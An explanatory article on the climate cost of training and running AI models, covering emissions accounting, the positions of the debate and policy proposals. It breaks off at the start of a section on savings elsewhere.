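# The climate cost of training and using AI models, and the policies proposed to reduce it

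## How computing for AI becomes greenhouse gas emissions

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Setting these parameters and running the finished model for users both take a great deal of computation. Most of the resulting greenhouse gas comes from the power stations that supply the electricity, and the rest comes from making the chips, servers and buildings. Emissions from the same computation can therefore vary several-fold, depending on where it runs and on what equipment.

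### Training and inference

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters from data. Developers do it before they release a model and repeat it for new versions. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. A training run takes the same amount of computation however many people later use the model, while the computation for inference grows with every request.

Training also involves more than one long run. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) describes an experimentation phase, in which researchers train many trial versions on part of the data before the full run. It cites a 2022 article from Facebook that put experimentation at 10% of the power, training at 20% and inference at 70%, averaged over all the company's machine learning. The split differs between developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that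 tracks AI's use of computing, puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half for research and training and half for inference in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The final run also accounts for less than half of spending on computing for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. An emissions figure for the final run alone leaves out much of the computing that went into the model.

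### From chips to electricity

Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs); Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Accelerators sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and memory, which feed them data and also draw power. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, measured server power across Google's fleet. A server with four TPU v5p chips drew 2,176 watts on average, and the chips used about 1,320 of those. An estimate that counted only the chips would leave out nearly 40% of the server's power.

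The servers are housed in data centres, which also need cooling, power conversion and backup batteries. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), attributes around 60% of the electricity used in modern data centres to servers, and up to about 5% each to storage and networking. Cooling's share ranges from about 7% at the efficient sites of the largest cloud companies to over 30% at less efficient ones that businesses run for themselves.

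The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 means no overhead, and 1.5 means an extra half kilowatt-hour for every kilowatt-hour of computing. The industry average is 1.52, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), a survey of operators. The average falls to 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight, and new sites routinely report 1.3 or lower.

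A building full of idle servers can have a very low PUE, because PUE does not measure whether the computing equipment is doing useful work. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the energy used by a typical text request to Google's Gemini assistant. Active accelerators used 58%, and the processors and memory beside them used 25%. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges and failures, used 10%, slightly more than the 8% for cooling and other overhead.

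The energy of a training run, or of a period of inference, follows from four quantities:

**Energy = number of accelerators × average power × hours × PUE**

"Average power" should be the power that each accelerator and its share of the server actually draw. Outside estimates often use the chip's rated maximum instead, but Schneider and colleagues note that the actual draw of one TPU model can vary by 60% depending on its workload.

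Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 accelerators that draw 1 kilowatt (kW) each for 60 days, or 1,440 hours, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.1. The computing equipment uses 10,000 × 1 kW × 1,440 hours = 14.4 million kilowatt-hours, or 14.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Multiplying by the PUE brings the total to 15.84 GWh. At the survey's average PUE of 1.52, the same run would take 21.9 GWh. One kilowatt is a round number, and newer chips need more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives a rating of 2.3 kW for one Rubin GPU.

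### From electricity to emissions

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams per kilowatt-hour. The grams are usually of CO2 equivalent (CO2e), a unit that adds up methane, nitrous oxide and other gases by their warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. The second formula is short:

**Emissions = energy × carbon intensity**

Using one GWh of electricity at 1 g/kWh emits one tonne, so at 400 g/kWh the example run's 15.84 GWh emits 15.84 × 400, or about 6,300 tonnes. At 50 g/kWh, which requires a grid with very little coal or gas, the run emits about 790 tonnes. The table also includes the 2025 averages from the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), which count only carbon dioxide.

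| Electricity supply | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Emissions of the example run (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon grid | 50 | 790 |
| European Union average | 170 | 2,700 |
| Round figure in the example | 400 | 6,300 |
| World average | 435 | 6,900 |
| China average | 530 | 8,400 |
| India average | 695 | 11,000 |

Location matters far more here than PUE. Moving the run from the average data centre to one with a PUE of 1.1 saves a little over a quarter of the energy, while emissions differ by a factor of fourteen between the grids in the top and bottom rows. The grids used for real models also vary widely. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce estimates that put the carbon intensity of the grid at 429 g/kWh for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and 57 g/kWh for BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size.

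Some data centres generate their own power. Developers in the United States who face long waits for a grid connection are planning on-site gas-fired plants. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity may supply data centres by 2030. For these sites, the formula must use the carbon intensity of the gas plant rather than that of the surrounding grid.

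Emissions from inference are usually given per request, by dividing the emissions over some period by the number of requests in it. The figure can also include a share of the training emissions. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of the research, describes one way to calculate that share, which is to divide the training emissions by the number of requests the model will answer in its lifetime. Nobody knows that number when the model is released. The 6,300 tonnes in the example would add 0.06 grams to each request if the model answered 100 billion requests, and 0.6 grams if it answered 10 billion.

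### Average and marginal emissions

The intensities in the table are averages, a grid's total emissions divided by its total output. Averages suit an inventory of past emissions but are a weaker guide to the effect of a new data centre, because the added demand does not draw evenly on every plant. A grid with many dams and reactors has a low average, but those plants may already be running as much as they can, so a gas plant meets the new demand. The extra emissions caused by one more unit of demand are called marginal emissions.

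The emissions rate for added demand has two versions, which can differ widely. The short-run rate treats the existing plants and power lines as fixed. The long-run rate also includes the plants that companies will build or close because of the new demand. Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, compared both with the average rate in a model of the US grid. They used each rate to predict the emissions from 31 daily patterns of added demand, then ran the model for 20 years with the demand included. Most patterns caused between 200 and 500 g/kWh. The typical error was 131 g/kWh for the long-run rate, 201 for the average and 476 for the short-run rate. The short-run rate was too high every time because it left out the wind and solar plants that the new demand led companies to build.

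Gagnon and Cole attribute the average rate's middling result to luck, because it overstated the share of hydropower and nuclear and understated that of wind and solar, and the two errors roughly cancelled. The long-run rate also had an advantage, since it came from the same model used to judge the results. On a real grid, it can only be as good as the forecast of what companies will build, but a data centre that will run for many years still calls for some such forecast. WattTime, an organisation that supplies data on marginal emissions, gives the example of a new data centre that existing plants ramp up at once to serve, and whose lasting demand may later lead to new capacity that is cleaner or dirtier than those plants.

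The choice of measure also affects operators who shift work to hours or places where power is cleaner. According to *ElectricityEmissions.jl* (2024), which presents software for comparing these measures, Sukprasert and colleagues found that average and short-run marginal signals were largely negatively correlated across 65 regions. An operator who follows the average may therefore move work into hours when each extra kilowatt-hour emits more.

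### Emissions from making the equipment

The emissions discussed so far are operational emissions, which come from the energy that runs the equipment. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the chips, servers and buildings. Schneider and colleagues estimate that these make up roughly 10% of the lifetime total for Google's AI hardware if electricity is counted at the grid's average emissions rate, and about 30% if the company's clean-power purchases are credited.

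Analysts assign embodied emissions to a single run by spreading them over the life of the hardware. Schneider and colleagues found that a TPU v5p, with its share of the server and building, has embodied emissions of about 1,100 kg over six years. If each of the 10,000 accelerators in the example had the same embodied emissions, 60 days of use would account for about 300 tonnes. The embodied share of the total rises as the electricity gets cleaner, from under 5% on the 400 g/kWh grid to more than a quarter on the 50 g/kWh grid.

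### Whose emissions they are

Most large companies account for their emissions using standards from the GHG Protocol, whose *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as a gas turbine beside its data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, which it may calculate using either the local grid's average or its clean-power contracts. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its chain of suppliers and customers, including those from manufacturing chips.

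The same tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in several companies' accounts. Emissions from a power station are Scope 1 for the station's owner, Scope 2 for the cloud company that buys the electricity, and can be Scope 3 for an AI developer that rents the cloud company's servers. The GHG Protocol accepts this overlap because each company has its own means of cutting the emissions, but warns against adding up Scope 3 figures across companies to get a total for a region.

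Under the corporate standard, a company also reports all of a server's embodied emissions in the year of purchase, whereas a life-cycle study spreads them over the server's years of use. A company that is adding servers quickly will therefore report more embodied emissions than a life-cycle study would count for that year.

### What outsiders have to guess

A developer can take most of these inputs from its own meters and logs. Outsiders usually lack the number of accelerators, the hours, the average power and often the location. Instead, they estimate how many arithmetic operations the training took and divide by the chip's actual speed, which is a fraction of its peak speed. Epoch AI, in its analysis of research spending, assumes that this fraction is between 15% and 35% for the main phase of training. On the chip it uses as a reference, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would then take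 8 to 19 million accelerator-hours, a range that includes the worked example's 14.4 million. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than two, even before accounting for uncertainty about the grid.

Estimating the grid's carbon intensity can add a larger error. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions for many published models, uses a world average of 445 g/kWh when it cannot determine a model's region. For a model trained at BLOOM's 57 g/kWh, that would overstate the emissions almost eightfold. PUE is easier to find, though operators tend to publish it as an average over all their sites.

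For inference, outsiders also need to know how many requests were made and which model handled each one. Rottenberg and colleagues point out that GPT-5 sends each request to a larger or smaller model depending on how difficult the request is, so even the user cannot tell which model handled it.

### The positions in dispute

The formulas are widely accepted, but people disagree about how much the emissions matter and what governments should do. Some consider the emissions substantial and want binding rules. In *“Bring Your Own Power” Can’t Fix Data Centers’ Emissions Problem*, for instance, Ramanan (2026) calls for emissions safeguards wherever data centres supply their own electricity. Others consider the emissions small and manageable, and can cite the IEA's projection that data centres of all kinds will cause about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035. Still others expect AI to offset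 its emissions through savings elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if the barriers to wider adoption come down.

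## The case that AI carries a substantial climate cost

AI's climate cost can be substantial even if AI causes only a small share of the world's emissions today. People who hold this view make five arguments, which concern growth, gas plants, the supply of clean power, fairness and secrecy. Each has its own premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others. The arguments also lead to different demands on companies and governments.

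### How the concern developed

Researchers in language technology were among the first to raise concerns about AI's climate cost. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated the emissions from training several language models of the day. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) summarises the result as a single run emitting as much as a trans-American flight. Other researchers later disputed the 2019 paper's highest figure. That paper made the mild recommendation that researchers report training time and prefer efficient hardware and methods.

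In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether people in the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English-language models when nobody was building comparable models for their language, Dhivehi.

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought many users, attention spread from training to inference and to the industry as a whole. Alex de Vries-Gao, known for estimating Bitcoin's electricity use, began publishing estimates for AI, working partly from chip production because companies gave no figures of their own. In 2025 Strubell wrote a paper on the rebound effect, the extra use that follows when a service becomes cheaper or more efficient. The co-authors were Sasha Luccioni, who had led the measurement of BLOOM's training emissions, and Kate Crawford, author of the book *Atlas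 of AI*. In *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) report the paper's conclusion that efficiency cannot ensure a net reduction without governance and constraints on demand.

By November 2026 the concern had reached COP31, the UN's annual climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey. Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a coalition of campaign groups, timed a long report on technology companies to coincide with the conference, and Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, spoke about AI there a week later.

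### Growth

A small source of emissions matters more if it grows while total emissions have to fall. Guterres (2026), in *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*, told leaders at COP31 that global emissions must fall by around 6% a year, and that current national plans would deliver at most a third of that. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a voluntary declaration, cites an IEA figure showing that electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which mainly hold accelerators, grew 50% in 2025.

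If world emissions fell by 6% a year, they would be 46% lower after ten years. A source whose emissions started at 1% of the total and grew by 10% a year would by then make up nearly 5%, and the rest of the economy would have had to cut its emissions faster to offset that growth.

The argument relies on an empirical claim about how fast AI's electricity use is growing and a forecast of future growth. Whether using more electricity raises emissions is also an empirical question, because it depends on which power plants supply it. The argument also requires a judgement that AI should not be among the activities allowed to grow while others cut their emissions further.

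People who argue that AI carries a substantial climate cost cite technology companies' own emissions figures. Fortune (2026) reported that emissions rose by nearly 50% at Google, 33% at Amazon, more than 23% at Microsoft and more than 60% at Meta over roughly the first five years of their climate commitments. These figures cover each company's entire business, including Amazon's warehouses and deliveries, so AI accounts for only part of the increase.

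CAAD's report, *Stop Big Tech's Climate Destruction*, compares technology companies' emissions with their own targets. The largest companies increased their electricity use by 240% between 2022 and 2025, according to an article about the report, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026). Joshi (2026), an energy analyst who wrote one of the report's chapters, said in a thread about it that the companies' emissions exceeded their targets by 310 million tonnes of CO2e. Microsoft's excess was 63 million tonnes, 630 times the saving it expected from a purchase of sustainable aviation fuel that it had publicised. CAAD also used a model of climate damage to project that the 310 million tonnes would push more than 122,000 people outside the range of a liveable climate.

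The 310 million tonnes are a better measure of how far companies missed their emissions targets than of AI's emissions. A company with no target would have added nothing to the figure, however much it emitted, and if two companies had the same emissions, the one with the stricter target would have added more. The overshoot is still relevant to how far governments should rely on the next round of corporate targets.

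### Lock-in

Gas plants built in 2026 to get data centres running quickly could emit for decades. Once an owner has paid for a plant, running it costs little more than the fuel, so the owner has a reason to keep it going even in years when emissions should be approaching zero. Nelder (2026) adds in *Data Center Emissions* that US utility regulators generally have no jurisdiction over plants on a data centre's own site, so they cannot press the developer to consider a solar farm, as they can with a utility.

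Nelder cites Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power projects and counts 189 gigawatts (GW) of proposed US gas capacity for data centres. Bloomberg News estimated that 99 proposed plants with a combined capacity of 126 GW would emit 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at normal running rates, about a fifth of what the US power industry emits now. Nelder scales this estimate up to 189 GW and gets 447 million tonnes, although scaling in proportion to capacity gives 477 million.

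Much of this capacity may never be built. Nelder acknowledges that developers have offered the same project to several regions at once, so the count includes duplicates and projects unlikely to be built. The IEA estimates 15 to 27 GW for 2030, at most a seventh of the proposed capacity. Lock-in would still be a problem at that scale, because at Bloomberg's rate the plants would emit 38 to 68 million tonnes a year for as long as they ran.

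It is harder to know how long these gas plants would run. A grid connection may eventually replace an on-site plant, or the owner may fit equipment to capture the carbon dioxide. *COP31 Offers Carbon Capture Life Jacket to Data Centers* (Noakes, 2026) reports that negotiators at COP31 removed a fossil fuel phase-out from the summit's accord and emphasized carbon capture. Noakes expects the industry to use carbon capture to ease concerns about gas-powered AI. If capture proved cheap and reliable on these plants, the argument that they lock in emissions would be much weaker.

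Some campaigners apply the idea of lock-in to business relationships as well as turbines. Kate Cell, who helps lead CAAD's policy work, objects to "business relationships that lock us into fossil fuels" in a statement that Joshi posted. In a press release, EPIC, a US privacy organisation, likewise rejects AI as a climate solution if it runs on fossil fuels and helps companies extract oil and gas. Calculations based on a data centre's electricity would not include the emissions from that extra oil and gas.

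### Displacement

A data centre that buys only clean power can still raise emissions. Suppose a new solar farm generates 100 GWh a year. Without the data centre, that power would replace output from gas plants emitting 400 g/kWh, cutting emissions by 40,000 tonnes a year. If the data centre uses the power instead, the gas plants keep running and the saving disappears. The company may still report zero emissions for that electricity, because its contract is with the solar farm.

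The conclusion follows only if the data centre's purchase of clean power does not lead anyone to build more of it. If the company's contract pays for a second solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built, the first farm can go on replacing gas. Limits on land, permits, equipment and grid connections make the second farm less likely, and these limits differ between countries.

Campaigners usually leave the argument implicit. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) comes close to stating it, objecting to the growth of data centres when resources are already scarce and the world needs to use less energy. The group campaigns for a fossil-free European power system and is focused on the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The group's *Big tech/big threat* (2026)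 warns of the effects on Europe's energy transition and complains that no comprehensive impact assessment has examined who will bear the costs.

According to Guterres, solar power met nearly three-quarters of the growth in global electricity demand in 2025. Such fast growth weakens the premise that clean power is scarce. But solar still grew by less than demand did, and with less new demand, more of the new solar power could have replaced coal and gas.

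### Fairness

Emissions from a data centre add to warming everywhere, but Schön and colleagues conclude from their review of the literature that environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while the benefits go to a few resource-rich actors. *Draining water and straining grids*, written by Rebbani for Greenpeace, describes how communities in India, Australia, Chile, Europe and the United States are contesting data centre projects over water, electricity costs, pollution and land. Water use and higher bills are not climate costs, but campaigners tend to raise them alongside emissions.

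Stiell did the same on 16 November 2026 at the launch of the Antalya pledge, saying that people should not have to accept higher bills, more pollution and deeper inequality now in exchange for promises. Borenstein and McDermott quote Stiell as adding, "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now." eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026) reports that Stiell also spoke of AI's "great potential and great peril", so Stiell was not rejecting the technology. The Sentinel's *UN Climate Chief Calls for AI Industry to Embrace Renewable Energy* (2026) reports that Stiell wanted the industry to invest in renewable power and make sure that developing countries benefit.

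The sentence about future savings could mean that the savings are too doubtful to count, which is an empirical claim. It could also mean that even real savings would not excuse the pollution, because somebody who loses a home to a flood in 2027 gains nothing from lower emissions in 2040. This second claim is moral, so later measurements cannot settle it. A person who cares only about total warming would reject it if AI caused large enough savings.

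An earlier report by Joshi, *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), checked the evidence for prominent claims that AI benefits the climate. Six climate groups were involved in the report, according to DeSmog's *Big Tech Accused of AI ‘Greenwashing’* (2026). Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Uncited claims may still be true, but Joshi's other finding is harder to answer. Most of the claims concerned older, narrower kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images, which use far less energy than the generative models behind chatbots. If that is right, many of the promised savings would be possible without most of the new data centres.

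### Secrecy

Outsiders have to guess most of the inputs to an emissions estimate, so they usually cannot check a claim that AI's emissions are small. Raza and colleagues note that general corporate reporting laws do not require companies to disclose training emissions for individual models. For GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, they can give only a range for training emissions, from about 4,200 to 18,900 tonnes. Google's breakdown of a typical Gemini request shows that a company can choose to publish more.

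Crawford wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that generative AI's environmental costs were soaring and mostly secret. Brazil, the UN and UNESCO raised the same problem at COP31, objecting that the public must accept claims about AI's climate impact without the data to judge them, according to IANS's *New global priorities target role of AI in climate information integrity* (2026). CAAD's spokesman, Philip Newell, accused Big Tech of "selling us hope while hiding the harms from us" (CAAD, *Big Tech “Selling Us Hope While Hiding The Harms From Us”*).

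Missing data can greatly affect the estimates. Borenstein and McDermott report that a Harvard University team had to model the emissions of 403 large US data centres, and that its estimate was two to three times as high as those of previous studies.

Secrecy makes high estimates as hard to check as low ones, however, and doesn't show that the hidden number is high. Raza and colleagues suggest that adapted versions of Llama 3, which Meta released for anyone to modify, together took between half and three times as much computing as the original. The 146 documented versions they cite took up to 500 accelerator-hours each, or at most 73,000 in total, about 1% of the original's 7.7 million. Their estimate would require thousands of undocumented versions, which nobody has counted.

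### What the critics want

Those who see secrecy as the main problem tend to ask for disclosure. Raza and colleagues propose a voluntary reporting standard for open models and no limits on what anyone may train. Schön and colleagues want much stricter rules, with independent verification instead of self-reporting and mandatory assessments before a developer releases a model or greatly expands its infrastructure. These assessments would weigh the social benefits against the environmental harm, so they could lead to the release or expansion being refused.

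Guterres called on AI companies in June 2026 to disclose their environmental impact and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. Meeting the renewable target would prevent lock-in, since no data centre could then depend on a gas plant. It would prevent displacement only if the companies' purchases led to new renewable plants.

The critics also disagree about voluntary promises. Stiell helped to launch the Antalya pledge, which calls for clean power and more openness but, by its own terms, creates no new obligations. According to eNCA, it had 80 endorsements at its launch, only ten of them from countries. The United States, China, the European Union, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed. The World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) calls for accountability to follow, while Jill McArdle of Beyond Fossil Fuels called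 the pledge a "distraction". Joshi wants regulation to replace trust in the companies' voluntary promises.

The most far-reaching demand is for an immediate moratorium on building large data centres. Beyond Fossil Fuels announced that communities in many European countries planned protests for 6 and 7 November 2026 to call for one. The growth and displacement arguments support this demand most strongly, because if the supply of clean electricity cannot keep up with AI, cleaner power contracts and fuller reporting will not stop emissions from rising.

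## The case that the cost is small or will be repaid

People who think AI's emissions get too much attention hold one or both of two views. One is that the emissions are small beside those from cars, heating or beef, and that governments can deal with them by cleaning up the electricity supply. The other is that AI will help the rest of the economy cut more emissions than its own computing causes. Either view could be right even if the other is wrong.

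### One person's use

In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, the data researcher Hannah Ritchie writes that she felt guilty about using AI before looking at the numbers. Asking ten questions a day for a year would emit about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, or 0.16% of the average Briton's annual 7 tonnes. Ritchie suspected that even this was about ten times too high, because newer estimates of the energy used per question were much lower. By comparison, changes to diet, driving, home heating or flying can often save tonnes a year.

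Andy Masley, in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, puts an average prompt at less than 1/150,000 of an American's daily emissions, including a share of training and hardware. Masley estimates that it takes about 1,000 prompts to raise a day's emissions by 1%. Reading the answers would take six and a half hours, during which the user would not be driving or doing much else that emits more.

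These figures are for chat. Agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, use far more energy. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A year at that rate would emit about 370 kg (range 150 to 730 kg), which is roughly 2% of an average American's footprint and half the emissions of a return flight between San Francisco and New York. Masley's point about reading time doesn't apply to agents, because they can work while their user is out driving, and several can work at once. On Hausfather's heaviest day, parallel agents used more than a third of an average US home's daily electricity.

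Hausfather is an unusually heavy user, but a petrol car still emits about twelve times as much as his AI use. For most people, giving up chatbots would be one of the least effective ways to cut emissions. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) suggests that people insulate their homes instead, but also argues that governments may need to make AI companies report their electricity use and energy sources.

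### From one user to an industry

The comparison is a poor guide to the industry's total, because chat accounts for so little of it. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, describes a rough IEA calculation in which ten billion text questions a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.65 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Companies don't publish how the rest is used. Some of it is training, and Ritchie thinks the largest part may be AI built into search results, social media feeds, advertising and office software. Much of that computing happens whether or not a person opens a chatbot, so counting prompts can badly understate even one person's share of AI's emissions.

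If a billion people used agents as heavily as Hausfather, at the same efficiency and on the US grid, their use would emit 370 million tonnes a year, slightly more than the 350 million tonnes the IEA projects for all data centres in 2035. Masley responds to this kind of sum by arguing that small amounts add up in absolute terms but not as a share of the total. An activity that makes up a 100,000th of each person's emissions makes up about a 100,000th of the world's.

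The arithmetic is right, but a small share of emissions can still be worth cutting. Joshi made this point in September 2026 against Al Gore, the former US vice-president, who is less worried than many campaigners about AI's emissions. Joshi wrote that plenty of climate measures would each save less than dealing with methane from landfills but would save a great deal together, so it makes no sense to dismiss each one for being smaller than landfill. Masley accepts part of the objection and, in *AI and the environment*, advises readers to compare the industry's total with other industries, not with anyone's lifestyle. The emissions of one prompt don't help a regulator decide whether to allow a gas plant for a data centre.

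Defenders of AI also reply that any new use of electricity tends to raise emissions. Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* describes a hypothetical machine that protects every American from cancer and needs 100 TWh of new generation. Running it would mean burning more gas and using clean power that could have replaced fossil fuels elsewhere. Most people would still want to run it, and would accept that emissions targets had become harder to meet. Masley adds that every industry produces new emissions each day, so treating only AI's emissions as new excuses older and larger sources.

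This is a good answer to anyone who objects to growth in AI's electricity use but not to growth in air conditioning. It works less well when the comparison is with electric cars and heat pumps, which also add demand but replace petrol and gas, whereas most AI replaces no fuel. The thought experiment also assumes the machine's benefit, but people disagree about how much good AI does. Slow Boring infers AI's value from the profits investors expect, though it acknowledges that profits leave out the harm done by warming.

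### A small share and a record of false alarms

Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Koomey's *New report out today* (2026). They caused roughly 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions from energy, according to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026). Jonathan Koomey has studied computing's electricity use since the 1990s and lists Microsoft and Intel among his consulting clients. He warns that people have overestimated this use for decades. Latitude Media's *A skeptic's take on AI electricity load growth* describes one example, a 1999 claim that the internet would soon need half of all US power generation, which Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory debunked.

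Koomey sees some of the same exaggeration in current forecasts, partly because developers may file duplicate requests for grid connections. US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. He argues that rapid growth is local. In a talk described in Koomey (2026), *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, he showed that there had been significant growth in only one of four large Ohio utility areas.

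John Q (2026) argues in *AI Electricity use* that current use of AI needs little electricity, and that this would stay true if demand grew at high but plausible rates, but that the growth needed to justify the market value of AI companies would be "staggering". If investors have valued these companies correctly, people who expect AI's electricity use to stay small have to explain how a much larger industry would need so little power. They usually point to improvements in efficiency.

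### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade. Most of them worked at Google. The forecast had a condition, which was that everyone in machine learning adopt four practices:

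| Practice | Reduction claimed |
|---|---|
| Efficient model designs | 5 to 10 times less computation |
| Chips built for machine learning | 2 to 5 times more computing per watt |
| Cloud data centres | 1.4 to 2 times less energy |
| Sites with clean power | 5 to 10 times lower emissions |

Multiplying the upper figures gives a hundredfold cut in energy and a thousandfold cut in emissions. By one calculation, training a model to match the quality of a well-known 2017 language model took 83 times less energy four years later and produced 747 times less emissions.

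Patterson and colleagues also corrected the highest figure in the 2019 paper by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, which was for an automated search for a better model design. The search emitted 3.2 tonnes, not the 284 tonnes estimated. The 2019 estimate had assumed that the search used older chips in an average data centre and full-size models, when the researchers had used small stand-ins. This supports Koomey's warning about overestimates, though Google had not published the information that would have prevented the error.

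The forecast relied on two further assumptions. One was that demand for computing would not grow faster than the savings. Google had checked its energy use for one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and each time machine learning took between 10% and 15% of the total. But the total was growing, so with a steady share, machine learning's energy use was growing too. The other assumption was that data centres' energy use would keep rising slowly. It had grown by only 6% from 2010 to 2018 while computing capacity grew by 550%, largely because companies moved work from inefficient server rooms to cloud data centres. Only 15% to 20% of work had moved by 2021, so large further savings seemed possible.

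The forecast's technical assumptions held up well. Chips kept improving, and the leading AI companies train their models in large, efficient data centres. But its assumptions about demand were wrong. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* reproduces IEA estimates that data centres' electricity use rose 80%, from about 270 TWh in 2020 to 485 TWh in 2025. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the move to the cloud could not help much this time, because AI companies were building in efficient data centres from the start.

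Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, tested the claim about training. They estimated the energy use and emissions of 234 notable models, calculating the chip-hours where developers had not published them. Chip efficiency rose exponentially, but so did the energy and emissions per training run, because developers used the better chips to train larger models. Emissions per training run still trended upwards when the researchers simulated electricity that became 25% cleaner every year after 2019, which would cut the emissions from each kilowatt-hour by 82% by 2025.

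Some of these estimates are very inaccurate. For BLOOM, the method gives 220 tonnes, while the published range is 50 to 80. But errors like that could not easily produce an exponential rise lasting more than a decade. The forecast's condition was arguably never met, since many developers did not choose the cleanest sites, but the simulation suggests that cleaner sites alone would not have been enough. The decade has a few years left, but the plateau forecast to come first had not appeared by 2025.

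### Cleaning up the power supply

Hausfather argues that clean electricity can keep AI's emissions manageable even if efficiency gains don't hold them down. AI chips do about 150 times as much arithmetic per unit of energy as they did in 2016, but AI's total energy use has still risen. On largely clean power, Hausfather's own AI emissions would fall by about 90%, and airlines have no comparable way to cut theirs.

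Many people conclude that climate policy should target power stations rather than AI. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (Omaar and Pasricha, 2026), written for a US technology-policy think tank, argues that electricity use becomes a policy problem only when it causes a specific harm, such as pollution or higher bills. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a gas plant does the same damage whether the power goes to a chatbot or an aluminium smelter. A carbon price or a clean-power rule covers both uses, while a cap on data centres does not reduce the smelter's emissions.

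According to MIT Sloan, John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk found, using a climate model, that AI's own emissions add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100 and that making AI four times as efficient barely changes the result. They want an economy-wide carbon price and disclosure of AI's environmental effects.

Some optimists even expect AI to speed up the shift to clean power. Bertelsen (2026), in *The Optimist's Case on AI and Climate*, compares AI companies to the US space programme, which helped to found the solar industry by paying high prices for early panels. Private companies have contracted for nearly 100 GW of clean power in the United States since 2022, and four technology companies account for most of it. Google's contract will help to reopen a nuclear plant in Iowa that closed in 2020. Microsoft has signed the first contract to buy power from a fusion plant, although fusion power is not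 yet commercial. Bertelsen concedes that AI will still make US power emissions higher over the next few years than they would otherwise have been.

The early evidence is consistent with that concession. Bittle (2026) reports that emissions from the US power sector rose by 4% in 2025, though that figure covers every use of electricity. In the Financial Times' *Big Tech's Data Center Boom Poised to Drive Up Carbon Emissions* (2026), Aaron Bergman of the research institute Resources for the Future says any increase in demand on the grid will probably raise emissions.

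Kim, Behar and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Data*, think that data centres' emissions can still level off if renewables supply more of their power. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to double between 2025 and 2030, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would have to halve in those five years to keep total emissions level. The IEA instead projects that emissions will double by 2035.

The argument for targeting the power sector is strong when a government is willing to act on it. Where there is no carbon price or binding clean-power rule, leaving data centres alone means accepting the extra emissions. Slow Boring proposes a carbon tax specifically on data centres, on the grounds that American voters dislike carbon taxes but also dislike data centres.

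### Savings elsewhere

The view that AI will repay its emissions starts from a simple sum:

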